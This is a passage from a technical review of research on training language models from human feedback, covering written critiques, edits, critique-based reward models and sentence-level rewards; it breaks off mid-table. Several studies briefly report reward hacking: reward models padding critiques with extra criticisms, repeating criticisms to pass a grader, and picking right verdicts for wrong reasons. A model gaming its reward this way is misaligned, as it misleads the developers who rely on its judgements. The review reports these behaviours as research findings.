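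Nvidia's results hint at the same effect. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used DPO to train one language model on the raters' comparisons and another on pairs derived from their ratings. The model trained on the raters' comparisons scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 (40.4 to 32.6) and on Arena-Hard (52.8 to 47.7), where a judge compares two answers. On MT Bench, where GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10, it scored only slightly higher (8.66 to 8.61). The researchers had also used MT Bench to choose which version of each model to keep, which may have narrowed that gap.

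Which format looks better depends on the test as well as the training data. RewardBench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard all score models on comparisons between answers, which could favour training on comparisons. But someone who asks a chatbot when to plant garlic usually sees only one answer and has to decide whether it is good enough.

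## Edited answers and written feedback, 2022 to 2025

Someone who sees only one answer can still explain what is wrong with it or fix it. OpenAI researchers suggested asking for both in 2019, after their raters struggled to agree on which of four flawed summaries was best. Between 2022 and 2025, several groups tried this, mostly by using the criticism to produce a better answer and training a model on that. The answers usually improved. But one project trained models on both feedback and comparisons from the same people, and timed both tasks. The comparisons improved the models more and took a third of the time.

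### From a comment to a better answer

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, introduced the basic method, which they later named imitation learning from language feedback (ILF):

1. A language model writes an answer.
2. A person writes feedback on it.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the answer and the feedback, and drafts several revisions.
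4. A program picks the revision that makes the best use of the feedback.
5. The developers train a model to produce that revision from the prompt alone.

Suppose a rater writes that the long garlic answer names the wrong season and repeats itself. The model drafts several shorter versions with a different season, and the best one becomes a demonstration, much like an answer written by a person. The trained model isn't given the feedback, so it has to learn to answer well on the first try.

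In the first test, the researchers themselves wrote feedback on 100 summaries of Reddit posts, and InstructGPT drafted 20 revisions of each summary. The researchers kept the revision closest in meaning to the feedback, as measured by a model that represents texts as lists of numbers, and trained GPT-3 on the revisions they kept. People preferred the trained model's summaries to the posters' own 51% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-3 trained on the unrevised summaries. Each figure comes from only 100 test posts, so its standard error is about 5 points.

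The method needs a model that can follow feedback. To test this, the researchers asked models to remove up to three specified words from a sentence full of insults and leave the rest unchanged. The 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.7% for a version with about 6.7 billion parameters.

### Feedback against comparisons from the same raters

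A year later, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 5,000 posts and paid annotators. For each post, one annotator chose between two summaries, described the most important shortcoming of a third, and wrote an ideal summary from scratch. The study is therefore an unusually direct test of comparisons, critiques and demonstrations.

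The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate either the annotators' summaries or the revisions. They used the comparisons to train a reward model, which picked the best of 64 summaries. Other people then judged each method's output against summaries annotators had written for the test posts. The times are averages from a smaller set of posts.

| Method | Annotator time per post | Win rate against human summaries |
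|---|---|---|
| Imitate the annotators' summaries | 196 seconds | 35.4% |
| Imitate the revisions (ILF) | 183 seconds | 36.0% |
| Best of 64, chosen by the reward model | 62 seconds | 45.1% |
| ILF, then best of 64 | 244 seconds | 50.8% |

Comparisons took the least time and gave the best result of any single kind of label. But they needed more computing, since the model had to write 64 summaries for every post. The starting models also differed, because the 64 summaries in the third row came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions and that the researchers couldn't train further.

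The 50.8% result suggests that the model learned something from the feedback that it hadn't learned from the comparisons. But the combined method used four times as much annotator time as comparisons alone. In the time spent on feedback, annotators could have made almost 15,000 more comparisons. Increasing the comparisons from 1,000 to 5,000 had raised reward-model accuracy from 67% to 73%, so the extra ones would probably have helped too, but the researchers didn't try this.

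Scheurer and colleagues reported that ILF beat training on human summaries, by 0.6 points in the evaluation above and by 2.4 points in an earlier one (31.3% to 28.9%). Each percentage has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so it is safer to call the methods equal. Even a tie is surprising, because the human summaries were better than the revisions. People judged that 74% of the human summaries dealt with the most important point in the feedback, compared with 57% of the revisions, even though the writers of the human summaries hadn't seen the feedback. The researchers attribute the result to the revisions being easier for GPT-3 to imitate. Even before training, it assigned them higher probabilities than the human summaries.

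Much of the improvement didn't depend on the feedback. When the researchers asked the model to improve a summary without telling it what was wrong, people preferred the new version 59% of the time. With feedback, the figure was 64%, and picking the best of five revisions raised it to 69%. Training on the original, unrevised summaries, which takes no annotator time, gave a win rate of 27.3% in the earlier evaluation, 4 points below ILF.

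Choosing the best revision was also harder than in the first project. The old measure of closeness to the feedback now did no better than picking at random, perhaps because the annotators' comments were more varied than the researchers' own had been. The researchers instead asked a language model whether each revision incorporated the feedback. Its choices beat random ones 56% of the time, compared with 63% for the reward model trained on comparisons and 65% for choosing the longest revision.

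### Feedback on code

Programs suit the method better because a computer can check the revisions. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023), people explained what was wrong with short Python programs that had failed their tests. A model then repaired the programs, and the researchers kept only the repairs that passed.

Training on those repairs raised the share of test problems that a 6-billion-parameter model solved on its first attempt from about 26% to 36%. They also worked better as training data than repairs written by people or the correct solutions supplied with the problems. As with the summaries, the model seems to have learned at least as much from model-written revisions as from human work.

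At first, though, the model could hardly use the feedback. Given a failed program and a relevant comment, it produced a working repair 2% of the time, against 0.4% with an unrelated comment. The researchers had to train a separate copy to make repairs, using examples people had written. They therefore needed human edits as well as feedback, and collected 195 sets of the two. Each set took 27 minutes on average and cost $23.

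Chen and colleagues also tried feedback written by a language model, which led to far fewer working programs than human feedback did. That supports paying people who understand the code. But the result is hard to extend to ordinary questions, because no automatic test can reject a revised answer about garlic that still gives the wrong season.

### Critiques with matching corrections

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI collected critiques and corrections together for *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). The task was to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. For each flaw in a model's summary, a rater wrote a critique and then a corrected summary, with each correction building on the last. The training set had about 15,000 critiques and 14,000 corrections for this task. The researchers trained a single model to write, critique and revise summaries.

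Raters who saw eight of the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than raters working alone, in about the same time. In one test, people wrote summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw, which raters found 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The help didn't make raters noticeably less accurate, since the writers of those summaries considered 71% of the raters' critiques valid with help and 73% without.

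It is less clear whether critiques improve comparisons. The researchers had first tried showing critiques to people who were choosing between two answers, and treated the combined judgement of five unaided raters as the correct choice. Critiques written by people made individual raters significantly more accurate. Critiques written by the model helped so little that the difference could have been chance.

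The benefits for the model's own answers were also uncertain. The largest models could improve their summaries by critiquing and then revising them, but this beat revising without a critique only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Writing eight revisions without a critique and keeping the best seemed to work at least as well for a similar amount of computing. Saunders and colleagues still considered training on written feedback very promising, but they didn't test whether the corrections improved the model's first answers.

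### Edits as extra comparisons

Meta found a simpler use for edits when it trained Llama 3. After choosing the better of two answers, a rater could improve it by rewriting it or by telling the model what to change. Meta then trained the reward model to rank the edited answer first, the chosen answer second, and the rejected answer last. A single edit turned one comparison into three, and Meta could use them all in its existing training system.

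If a rater changes only the season in an answer about garlic, the original and edited answers differ only in that respect, so the pair shows exactly what was wrong. But because the edited answer always wins, a reward model might learn to recognize traces of a human editor instead of better content. Having the language model make the changes the rater requests should reduce that risk.

Nobody outside Meta can tell how much the edits helped. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes no experiment that left them out, and says only that "a portion" of the data included an edit.

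In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked the parts of an answer they liked and disliked, and explained why. A model rewrote the disliked parts one by one, and the researchers paired each version with the one before it. Training on these pairs worked better than training on ordinary comparisons between two answers. It also worked better than pairing the original with a complete rewrite, which suggests that small, targeted changes are part of the advantage. But marking and explaining passages takes more work than picking a winner, so ordinary comparisons might do better given the same amount of rater time.

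### Edits that users make for themselves

People who use a model to draft emails or code often correct the draft before using it. The developer gets these edits for free, and the users have a reason to get them right. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to learn from them. A developer can train the model to imitate the edited text, use DPO with the edited text preferred to the draft, or use reinforcement learning to reduce the amount of editing.

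The researchers show mathematically that the best choice depends partly on how thoroughly people edit. If a user fixes everything, the edited text is an excellent demonstration. If the user corrects the greeting but leaves two clumsy paragraphs alone, imitation teaches the model to write paragraphs like them. The edited text is still better than the draft, so the comparison remains correct. Under the researchers' assumptions about how people edit, these pairs of drafts and edited texts follow the Bradley-Terry model.

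They tested imitation and DPO with another language model playing the user. This simulated user had hidden preferences, such as for bullet points or a second-person style, and edited drafts from an 8-billion-parameter model. A thorough user applied all its preferences, and a partial user applied only some. The table shows how much editing a thorough user still had to do on the trained model's answers, as a proportion of the answers' length, so lower is better.

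| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

On summaries, imitation worked well with thorough edits and hardly at all with partial ones, as the theory predicts. DPO beat imitation on emails with both kinds of edits, but on summaries with thorough edits it left the model worse than before training. Adding the two losses gave by far the best summaries but was no better than DPO alone on emails.

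Real users are less reliable than these simulated ones, which always knew what they wanted. Someone who doesn't know when to plant garlic will leave the wrong season in an answer, perhaps while tidying the wording, and the model will then be trained on the mistake. Misra and colleagues acknowledged that the methods still need testing with people. They also didn't test edits against ordinary comparisons between two answers.

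### HelpSteer3: feedback while answering

Nvidia followed HelpSteer2 with a dataset for applying human feedback when a user asks a question. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model writes an answer, a second critiques it, and a third uses the critiques to edit it. The user sees only the edited answer.

More than 7,000 people in over 80 countries supplied the data. For each answer, three to five of them each wrote 50 to 250 words of feedback, and the researchers kept the three pieces of feedback that agreed most, as they had for HelpSteer2. Other people then edited the answers to address the feedback. They skipped answers that most raters had called perfect, which needed no editing, or not helpful at all, which needed rewriting from scratch. After cleaning, about 82,000 answers had feedback and 14,500 had edits.

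After training to imitate the human editors, the editing model at first returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the feedback pointed out clear faults. Good editors keep most of the original words, so a model can score well on an imitation loss by copying the whole answer. The researchers stopped the copying by training a reward model on comparisons in which a good edit beat either a poor edit or no edit, and then using reinforcement learning.

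The system raised the Arena-Hard score of Meta's Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, from 62.4 to 74.8. Nvidia's own model, which had scored 85.0 after training with the HelpSteer2 reward model, rose only to 87.0, and both of its scores are uncertain by about plus or minus 1.5 points.

The feedback itself seems to have helped only with difficult questions. An editing model trained without feedback scored 84.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 86.4 for a similarly trained one that could read it. On the easier prompts of AlpacaEval 2, the editor without feedback scored higher, 67.4% to 64.4%. When Nvidia's model critiqued and edited its own answers with no special training, it scored 84.6 on Arena-Hard, no better than its unedited answers.

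The system scored higher with more computing. The researchers had the model write eight answers to each question, gave each answer 16 useful pieces of feedback, and used a reward model to pick the best of the eight edited answers. This generated about 16 times as much text as a single answer and scored 91.0. Picking the best of 16 unedited answers took a similar amount of computing and scored 88.5. The final system scored 92.7, but part of the improvement came from a newer reward model, which the researchers didn't try on the 16 unedited answers.

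People also compared the system's answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. Of the 44 prompts with usable judgements, the system's answer was better on 16, worse on 7 and about the same on 21. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would happen about 9% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then trained models to imitate the system's answers, so that they could give similar answers without the extra steps. Nvidia's model improved from 85.0 to 88.4, about the score it had reached by picking the best of 16 answers. Llama 3.3 rose from 62.4 to 88.8. Some of that gain must come from imitating a stronger model, because Nvidia's model wrote the first drafts of the answers. The researchers didn't train a model on the best of 16 unedited answers, which would have shown how much the feedback and edits contributed.

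### Time, skill and shelf life

Written feedback on the Reddit summaries took three times as long as a comparison and only 7% less time than writing a whole summary. It should save more time on long answers, where a rater can identify a mistake in a sentence but might need a page to write a corrected answer. Nvidia and Meta didn't report how long their raters spent on edits.

The quality of edits depends heavily on the editor. Early in the HelpSteer3 project, many editors ignored the feedback and made whatever changes they thought were needed. Their edits shortened answers on average, and the researchers suspected this was because deleting text is easier than writing it. Written feedback requires less writing skill, since the model does the rewriting, but the rater still has to find the fault and explain it. When Scheurer and colleagues trained a model on only 100 comments from paid annotators,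 it performed worse than the instruction-tuned model that had written the original summaries. They had previously outperformed that instruction-tuned model by training on 100 of their own comments, and they thought the difference in the feedback might be a large part of the reason for the worse result.

Saunders and colleagues argued more generally that editing will become less useful as models improve. An editor has to produce the improvement instead of just recognizing it, so the editor's ability limits what the model can learn. Their data already showed that people had less to correct in the answers of better models. Raters judged fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries to be free of faults, compared with more than 30% of the best model's.

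Edits can also go out of date. Once a model writes better answers than the edited ones, imitating them makes it worse. The edited answer is still better than the original, but the model may no longer make the mistake that the editor fixed. None of these projects measured how quickly this happens. Scheurer and colleagues came closest, by collecting feedback in rounds of 100 comments, with each round on summaries from the latest model. A model trained on three rounds together beat one trained on 300 comments on the first model's summaries 56% of the time. Two rounds gave no benefit, and neither did training on the rounds one after another instead of together.

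Comparisons also become less useful as they get older. In the same project, a reward model trained on 5,000 new comparisons predicted the annotators' choices 73% of the time. One trained on 90,000 comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 summarization project was right 69% of the time, though the earlier raters may also have had different tastes.

A model that has learned to give feedback may stay useful for longer than any single edit. Nvidia's feedback and editing models learned from the answers of other, mostly weaker models, but they still improved the answers of Llama 3.3, which wasn't one of those models. Nvidia's stronger model gained much less, perhaps because the feedback was already less useful to it, or just because a model scoring 85 has less room to improve.

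## Human critiques for training reward models, 2024 to 2026

Developers can also use critiques to train the reward model itself. An ordinary reward model outputs a single number, so it cannot reproduce a rater's explanation that the long garlic answer names the wrong season. When Nvidia trained a model to imitate its HelpSteer2 raters' reasons, the model's verdicts became less accurate. Researchers have since tried giving critiques to a reward model as extra input and using them as a standard for grading the reasons it writes.

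### Critiques as extra reading

A reward model that outputs only a number can still take a critique as input, but it then needs a critique for every answer it scores. That includes every answer a language model generates during tuning, and no developer can pay people to write that many. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had language models write the critiques instead.

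The researchers, most of them at the AI company Cohere, started with 5,000 human comparisons. A language model wrote a short critique of each answer, and the researchers trained the reward model on the answers and critiques together. The same language model then critiqued the test answers.

Critiques could raise or lower a reward model's accuracy, depending on their quality. When the reward model started from a 7-billion-parameter base model, critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised its accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions from 54.5% to 75.0%, while critiques from a 7-billion-parameter chat model lowered it to 43.1%. The benefit was much less consistent for Command R, a larger model that Cohere had already tuned on many preferences. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised its Chat-Hard score from 73.9% to 82.5% but lowered its reasoning score from 90.3% to 87.1%.

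The benefit also shrank as the number of comparisons grew. With critiques from Command R+, another Cohere model, 5,000 comparisons were about as useful as 90,000 without critiques. At 200,000 comparisons, the reward models with and without critiques scored about the same. Meta's researchers had given a similar reason for dropping the margin from Llama 3.

Ye and colleagues estimated that one high-quality critique is worth about 40 comparisons, because 5,000 comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques beat 200,000 without any. Some of that advantage may come from GPT-4 Turbo's own judgement, since a critique that calls an answer wrong nearly reveals which answer is better. The researchers argued against this by asking Command R+ to score the answers itself, which it did badly. But it got only 6.7% of the reasoning pairs right, when guessing would get half, presumably because it often gave both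 answers the same score out of ten and a tie counted as an error. Asking it to pick the better answer would have been a fairer test.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A generative reward model is a language model that reads a prompt with two answers, writes a critique of them, and then names the better one. A human critique is therefore an example of what the model has to write.

Developers usually train these models by reinforcement learning on ordinary comparisons. The model judges the same pair several times, often eight, and receives a reward of 1 each time it picks the answer the rater picked. An algorithm called GRPO then makes the judgements with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

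Similar training works well in mathematics, where a bad method rarely leads to the right answer. But a verdict has only two values, so a random guess is rewarded half the time. Suppose the model prefers the short garlic answer in one judgement because the long one gives the wrong season, and in another because the short one has fewer exclamation marks. Both judgements receive a reward of 1, and training reinforces both. If the model picks the short answer in all eight judgements, none scores above average, so it learns nothing from the pair, even if its reasons differ.

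*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reach correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. It used HelpSteer3-Preference, a 2025 Nvidia dataset in which raters compared two answers and explained their choice in writing. A model's critique counted as flawed if its main points didn't match the rater's. Flawed critiques accompanied 26% of the correct verdicts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter generative reward model. These figures probably overstate the problem, because a sound reason that the rater didn't mention also counts as a flaw.

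*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from a second group at Alibaba, shows that a model can agree with a human rater's choice without giving the rater's reasons. In one example, a user wanted adverts of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The rater preferred the second of two answers, mainly because the first left out the product's name and ran over the limit. OpenAI's o3 chose the same answer and gave both reasons. The smaller o3-mini also chose it, but cited its emoji and a heading that promised adverts under 100 characters, and gave none of the rater's reasons. Across the whole test, the two models' verdicts were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's reasons matched the raters' almost 50% less often.

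### Marking a critique against a person's

Wang, Wang and colleagues' method, RM-NLHF, pays the generative reward model a bonus when its reasons match the rater's:

- 0 for a wrong verdict
- 1 for a right verdict
- 1 + λ for a right verdict with a matching critique

where λ sets the size of the bonus, up to 1. (Output in the wrong format earns −1.) Another language model, GPT-5-mini, picks out the main points in both critiques and counts the matches. Precision, P, is the share of the model's points that the rater also made, and recall, R, is the share of the rater's points that the model made. The two combine into a score called F1:

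F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The model earns the bonus if F1 is above 0.5. Suppose the rater's one main point is that the long garlic answer gives the wrong season. A critique that makes this point and one other has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, so it earns the bonus. With five other points instead of one, F1 drops to 0.29. The researchers first tried recall alone, and the reward model learned to list many criticisms, which made it more likely to include the rater's. Even with F1, it eventually learned to repeat the same criticism, so they told GPT-5-mini to check for repetition.

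The human critiques made this marking much more reliable. The researchers labelled 49 of the model's critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. GPT-5-mini's verdicts matched 24 of those labels when it judged the critiques directly, and 42 when it compared their main points with the rater's.

Most preference datasets, however, don't include written reasons. Only 36,255 of the 164,062 comparisons in the main experiment had human critiques. For the rest, Wang and colleagues trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the prompt, the two answers and the generated critique. They kept updating MetaRM on the human-critiqued pairs during training because the generated critiques kept changing. Developers want on-policy comparisons for the same reason.

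In a smaller experiment, half the human critiques were hidden. Giving the bonus only where critiques were available worked worse than never giving it, perhaps because the model was then trained on two inconsistent reward scales. When MetaRM was used where critiques were missing, the results were about as good as with all the critiques.

In the main experiment, the fairest baseline is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without the bonus. The published averages are 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without it, but the 64.8% figure leaves out one of the seven benchmarks. Over all seven, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.6% to 63.4%, a gain of 1.9 points before rounding. It helped on every benchmark, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. Training with the bonus took 26% longer.

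The critiques changed more noticeably. They contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the baseline. Words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became rarer.

### EnGRICH: from critiques to criteria

RM-NLHF reduces a rater's critique to a yes or no. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, a study from October 2026, keep more of the detail. A large language model turns each human critique into a short list of points that a good judgement of that pair should make. Two smaller models then learn from these lists:

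- The rubric generator learns to write a list from the prompt and the two answers alone, so it can also write one for a pair that nobody has critiqued.
- The verifier reads the generative reward model's critique and marks each point on the list as matched, missing or incorrect.

If m points are matched, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique's score is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose the list for the garlic answers has three points. The critique correctly notes that the season is wrong, doesn't mention that the long answer repeats itself, and wrongly calls the short answer incomplete. Its score is 2/5, or 0.4. A right verdict earns 1 plus half the score, here 1.2, and a wrong verdict still earns 0.

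The lists also help when all eight judgements of a pair are wrong, which would normally leave nothing to learn from. The reward model receives one of its failed critiques with the verifier's marks, but not the rater's choice, and judges the pair again. If the new judgement is correct, it replaces the failed one, and training reinforces it.

Li and colleagues used 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of them with human critiques from HelpSteer3-Preference. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks for two starting models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B. The averages for the two partial versions of EnGRICH were calculated from their published scores on each benchmark.

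| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating the human critiques and verdicts | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH, lists used only on pairs with human critiques | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| EnGRICH, rubric generator frozen after its first training | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

The full method beat training on verdicts alone by 3.3 points with the smaller model and 2.9 with the larger. RM-NLHF gained 0.3 points with one and lost 0.2 with the other, so its original gain may not be robust. But Li and colleagues were running a competitor's method, with a third as many human critiques and different starting models, so the test wasn't neutral.

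Using the lists only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques gained 1.3 points with the smaller model and nothing with the larger. Freezing the rubric generator after it had learned from the human critiques removed almost all the benefit with one model and left the other worse than training on verdicts alone. Most of the improvement therefore depended on training the generator further, on all 60,000 pairs. For the 48,000 pairs without critiques, this training used only the recorded preference, and the generator received a higher reward for lists that gave higher scores to critiques with the right verdict.

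Accuracy rose at each step when Li and colleagues increased the number of human critiques from 0 to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 while keeping all the comparisons. The verifier, however, hardly improved. The raters mainly contributed knowledge of which points to check, since the models could already do the checking.

### Supervising the reasons without human critiques

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, from November 2026, describes STEP-GRM, a method that trains on machine-written evaluations instead. A Qwen model with 397 billion parameters evaluated about 109,000 pairs, and the researchers kept only the evaluations whose verdict matched the preference label. They used human feedback from HelpSteer3 to test the result.

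Their generative reward model lists criteria for comparing two answers, decides which answer is better on each criterion or calls a tie, and then gives an overall verdict. A separate model, the probe, judges the answers on one criterion at a time without seeing that verdict. The reward model gets a higher reward when its decisions on the criteria agree with the probe's. If it calls the short garlic answer friendlier because it prefers that answer overall, the probe should disagree. The researchers also used reference lists of criteria during training to teach the model which ones to choose.

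The experiment shows the problem with verdict-only training more directly than the earlier studies do. On HelpSteer3 pairs, reinforcement learning on verdicts raised the model's accuracy at picking the preferred response from 72.8% to 74.9%, but lowered its share of correct decisions on the individual criteria behind that choice from 58.6% to 54.3%. With the full method, both measures improved, to 76.7% and 65.8%.

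The gain on standard benchmarks was smaller. Averaged over RewardBench and RM-Bench, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 79.7%, compared with 78.3% when trained on verdicts alone. This gain was smaller than EnGRICH's, but the benchmarks, data and amount of training differed. Nobody has yet trained the same reward model on human critiques and on machine-written ones to see whether the human ones are worth paying for.

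### From benchmarks to assistants

Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well an assistant tuned with it will turn out. Ye and colleagues didn't tune an assistant. The November study did, and the assistant tuned with its 8-billion-parameter reward model did slightly better than one tuned with a strong ordinary reward model, averaging 48.8% against 47.1% across three win rates. But the researchers didn't tune an assistant with the verdict-only version, so the result doesn't show whether supervising the reasons helped.

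Three studies made that comparison, and all found a benefit. Wang, Wang and colleagues used each of their two 7-billion-parameter reward models to tune the same language model for 100 steps. On Arena-Hard prompts, AI judges preferred the answers from the model tuned with RM-NLHF 52% of the time and the other model's 39% of the time, with the rest ties. The RM-NLHF model's answers were also shorter, so length doesn't explain its lead. That lead is surprisingly large for a reward model that was only 1.9 points more accurate, but its size depended on the judge. It was 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro and 6 with Kimi K2.5.

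The same two reward models also chose one of eight programs for each problem on HumanEval+, a coding test. The language model had solved 77% of the problems in a single attempt. The success rate was 75% when the verdict-only reward model chose the program and 86% when the one trained with critiques did.

Li and colleagues tuned a 4-billion-parameter assistant, also for 100 steps:

| Reward model | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
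|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 84.8% | 39.6% | 15.2% |
| Verdicts only | 83.7% | 40.5% | 19.2% |
| RM-NLHF | 84.1% | 40.4% | 19.7% |
| EnGRICH | 87.1% | 42.8% | 21.4% |

The IFEval result is the most reassuring because that benchmark tests instructions that can be checked objectively, such as a word limit. The other two rely on AI judges, which may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model. The third study, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, reports a 7% improvement in creative writing over verdict-only training.

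None of these studies had people judge the tuned assistants' answers. The assistants were also small and tuned only briefly, so the results don't show whether better reasons protect against the over-optimization that Stiennon and colleagues saw when they tuned harder.

### How much of the older result survives

Nvidia's 2024 finding that imitating human critiques works less well than training on verdicts alone still holds. Li and colleagues got the same result, although their imitating model saw only a fifth of the comparisons. The newer methods let the model write critiques in its own words and reward it for making the right points.

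Critiques haven't made ordinary reward models obsolete either. On the seven benchmarks that Wang, Wang and colleagues used, their 7-billion-parameter critique-writing model scored 63.4%, while an 8-billion-parameter model that outputs only a number scored 68.7%. Their 32-billion-parameter version scored 73.0%, just above a number-only model more than twice its size. These models differed in their training data and starting points, so the scores allow only a rough comparison. Writing a critique also takes far more computing than producing a number.

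It is also unclear whether critiques are the best use of raters' time. Written feedback took three times as long as a comparison in Scheurer and colleagues' project. At that rate, raters could have made 36,000 more comparisons in the time needed for EnGRICH's 12,000 critiques, on top of the 60,000 it already had. If each doubling of the number of comparisons added 1.1 points, as in OpenAI's summarization project, the extra comparisons would add about 0.7 points, much less than EnGRICH gained. The critiques probably also took less time than this assumes, because the raters had already read both answers to choose between them. But this estimate combines figures from very different projects, and none of the studies tested it.

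The critiques supplement the comparison rather than replace it. In RM-NLHF and EnGRICH, a judgement that contradicts the rater's choice gets no reward, however good its reasons. When Wang, Wang and colleagues dropped this rule and gave the bonus for wrong verdicts as well, average accuracy fell from 63.4% to 62.8%, and the critiques stopped improving late in training.

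## Marked passages and separate rewards, 2023 to 2025

RM-NLHF and EnGRICH used critiques to train a better judge, but an assistant tuned against that judge still received one reward for each whole answer. If a rater finds the wrong season in one sentence of a long answer about garlic, they could instead mark that sentence, and training could then discourage it and leave the others alone. Two projects, in 2023 and 2025, trained better models from such marks than from comparisons that took raters about as long. Few richer labels have passed such a test, but marking hasn't become common practice.

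### Which sentence earned the verdict

In ordinary RLHF, the reward arrives after the last word of an answer. If a 300-word answer scores badly, the training algorithm has to determine which words to make less likely, a problem called credit assignment.

Suppose an answer has 15 sentences, each of which adds or subtracts one point with equal chance, and the algorithm receives only the total. Answers with a good opening sentence score 2 points more on average than answers with a bad one, but the other 14 sentences typically move the total up or down by 3.7 points (the square root of 14). It takes about 56 scored answers, half of them with a good opening, for the 2-point difference to reach twice its standard error, but one answer is enough if a rater labels the opening sentence itself.

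Developers have many thousands of comparisons, so much of this noise averages out. *T-REG* (2024) points out that DPO also divides the credit among words automatically. DPO's score for an answer, β log(π/π₀), is a sum with one term for each token (a word or piece of a word). If the wrong season keeps appearing in rejected answers while a cheerful greeting appears equally often in chosen and rejected ones, training mainly lowers the terms for the season.

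Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tested how much the timing of the reward matters. They tuned GPT-2 to continue web text without producing toxic language, using an existing toxicity classifier as the reward model. One version received a single reward at the end of the text, and another received a reward after every sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity since the previous one. Apart from a constant, the sentence rewards add up to the single final reward, so only the timing differed.

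The researchers generated four continuations of each prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score among them. This score averaged 0.192 before tuning, 0.130 after tuning with a single reward for the whole text, and 0.081 with a reward for every sentence, which also produced more fluent text. The continuations were at most 48 tokens long, and it should be harder to work out which parts of a 300-word answer earned the reward.

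### Three kinds of mistake, three reward models

Wu and colleagues used human marks for their main experiment. Raters read a factual question, some Wikipedia passages and an answer from T5-large, a small language model trained on 1,000 human-written answers. They marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and claims that were false or unsupported by the passages. If the answer left something out, they marked the passage sentences that contained it. Finally, they corrected the answer.

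WebGPT's raters had also annotated individual claims, but here the annotations directly trained three reward models:

- The relevance model gives +1 or −1 to each clause, meaning any stretch of text between commas, semicolons or full stops.
- The factual model gives +1 or −1 to each sentence.
- The completeness model gives one score to the whole answer. It learned from pairs that a program built out of the raters' corrections, ranking an answer higher if it covered more of the passage sentences that the corrected answer used.

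During tuning, the reward for each token t is

reward(t) = w₁R₁(t) + w₂R₂(t) + w₃R₃(t) − β log[π(t)/π₀(t)]

where R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the relevance, factual and completeness verdicts on whatever clause, sentence or answer ends at that token, and 0 if none ends there. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The researchers set the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. A one-clause sentence that is relevant but names the wrong season therefore earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 at its last token, and a true, relevant sentence beside it earns 0.8.

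The weights can decide which answer wins. Suppose a short answer about garlic gives the season and the planting depth in two one-clause sentences. A longer answer adds a true sentence with three clauses about soil, watering and harvest. The relevance model rejects all three clauses because nobody asked about them, while the completeness model likes the extra detail. Leaving out the drift penalty, the totals are:

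| Answer | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Total with w₁ = 0.2 | Total with w₁ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | +2 | +2 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Long | −1 | +3 | +1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Wu and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they trained models with these two values of w₁. The lower relevance weight made answers 46% longer on average. The reward models scored 86% of sentences as free of factual errors, up from 76%, and 43% of clauses as free of relevance errors, down from 64%. When the researchers removed the relevance model, the language model copied long stretches of the passages. When they removed the factual model instead, it answered directly and invented facts.

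### What the marks gained

The same 15 raters also supplied ordinary comparisons. For each question, marking and correcting one answer took about six minutes and cost about $1.65, roughly the same as comparing four answers with one another, which gives six pairs. Both methods started from the same model and used the same questions.

| Training | Clauses without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score |
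|---|---|---|---|
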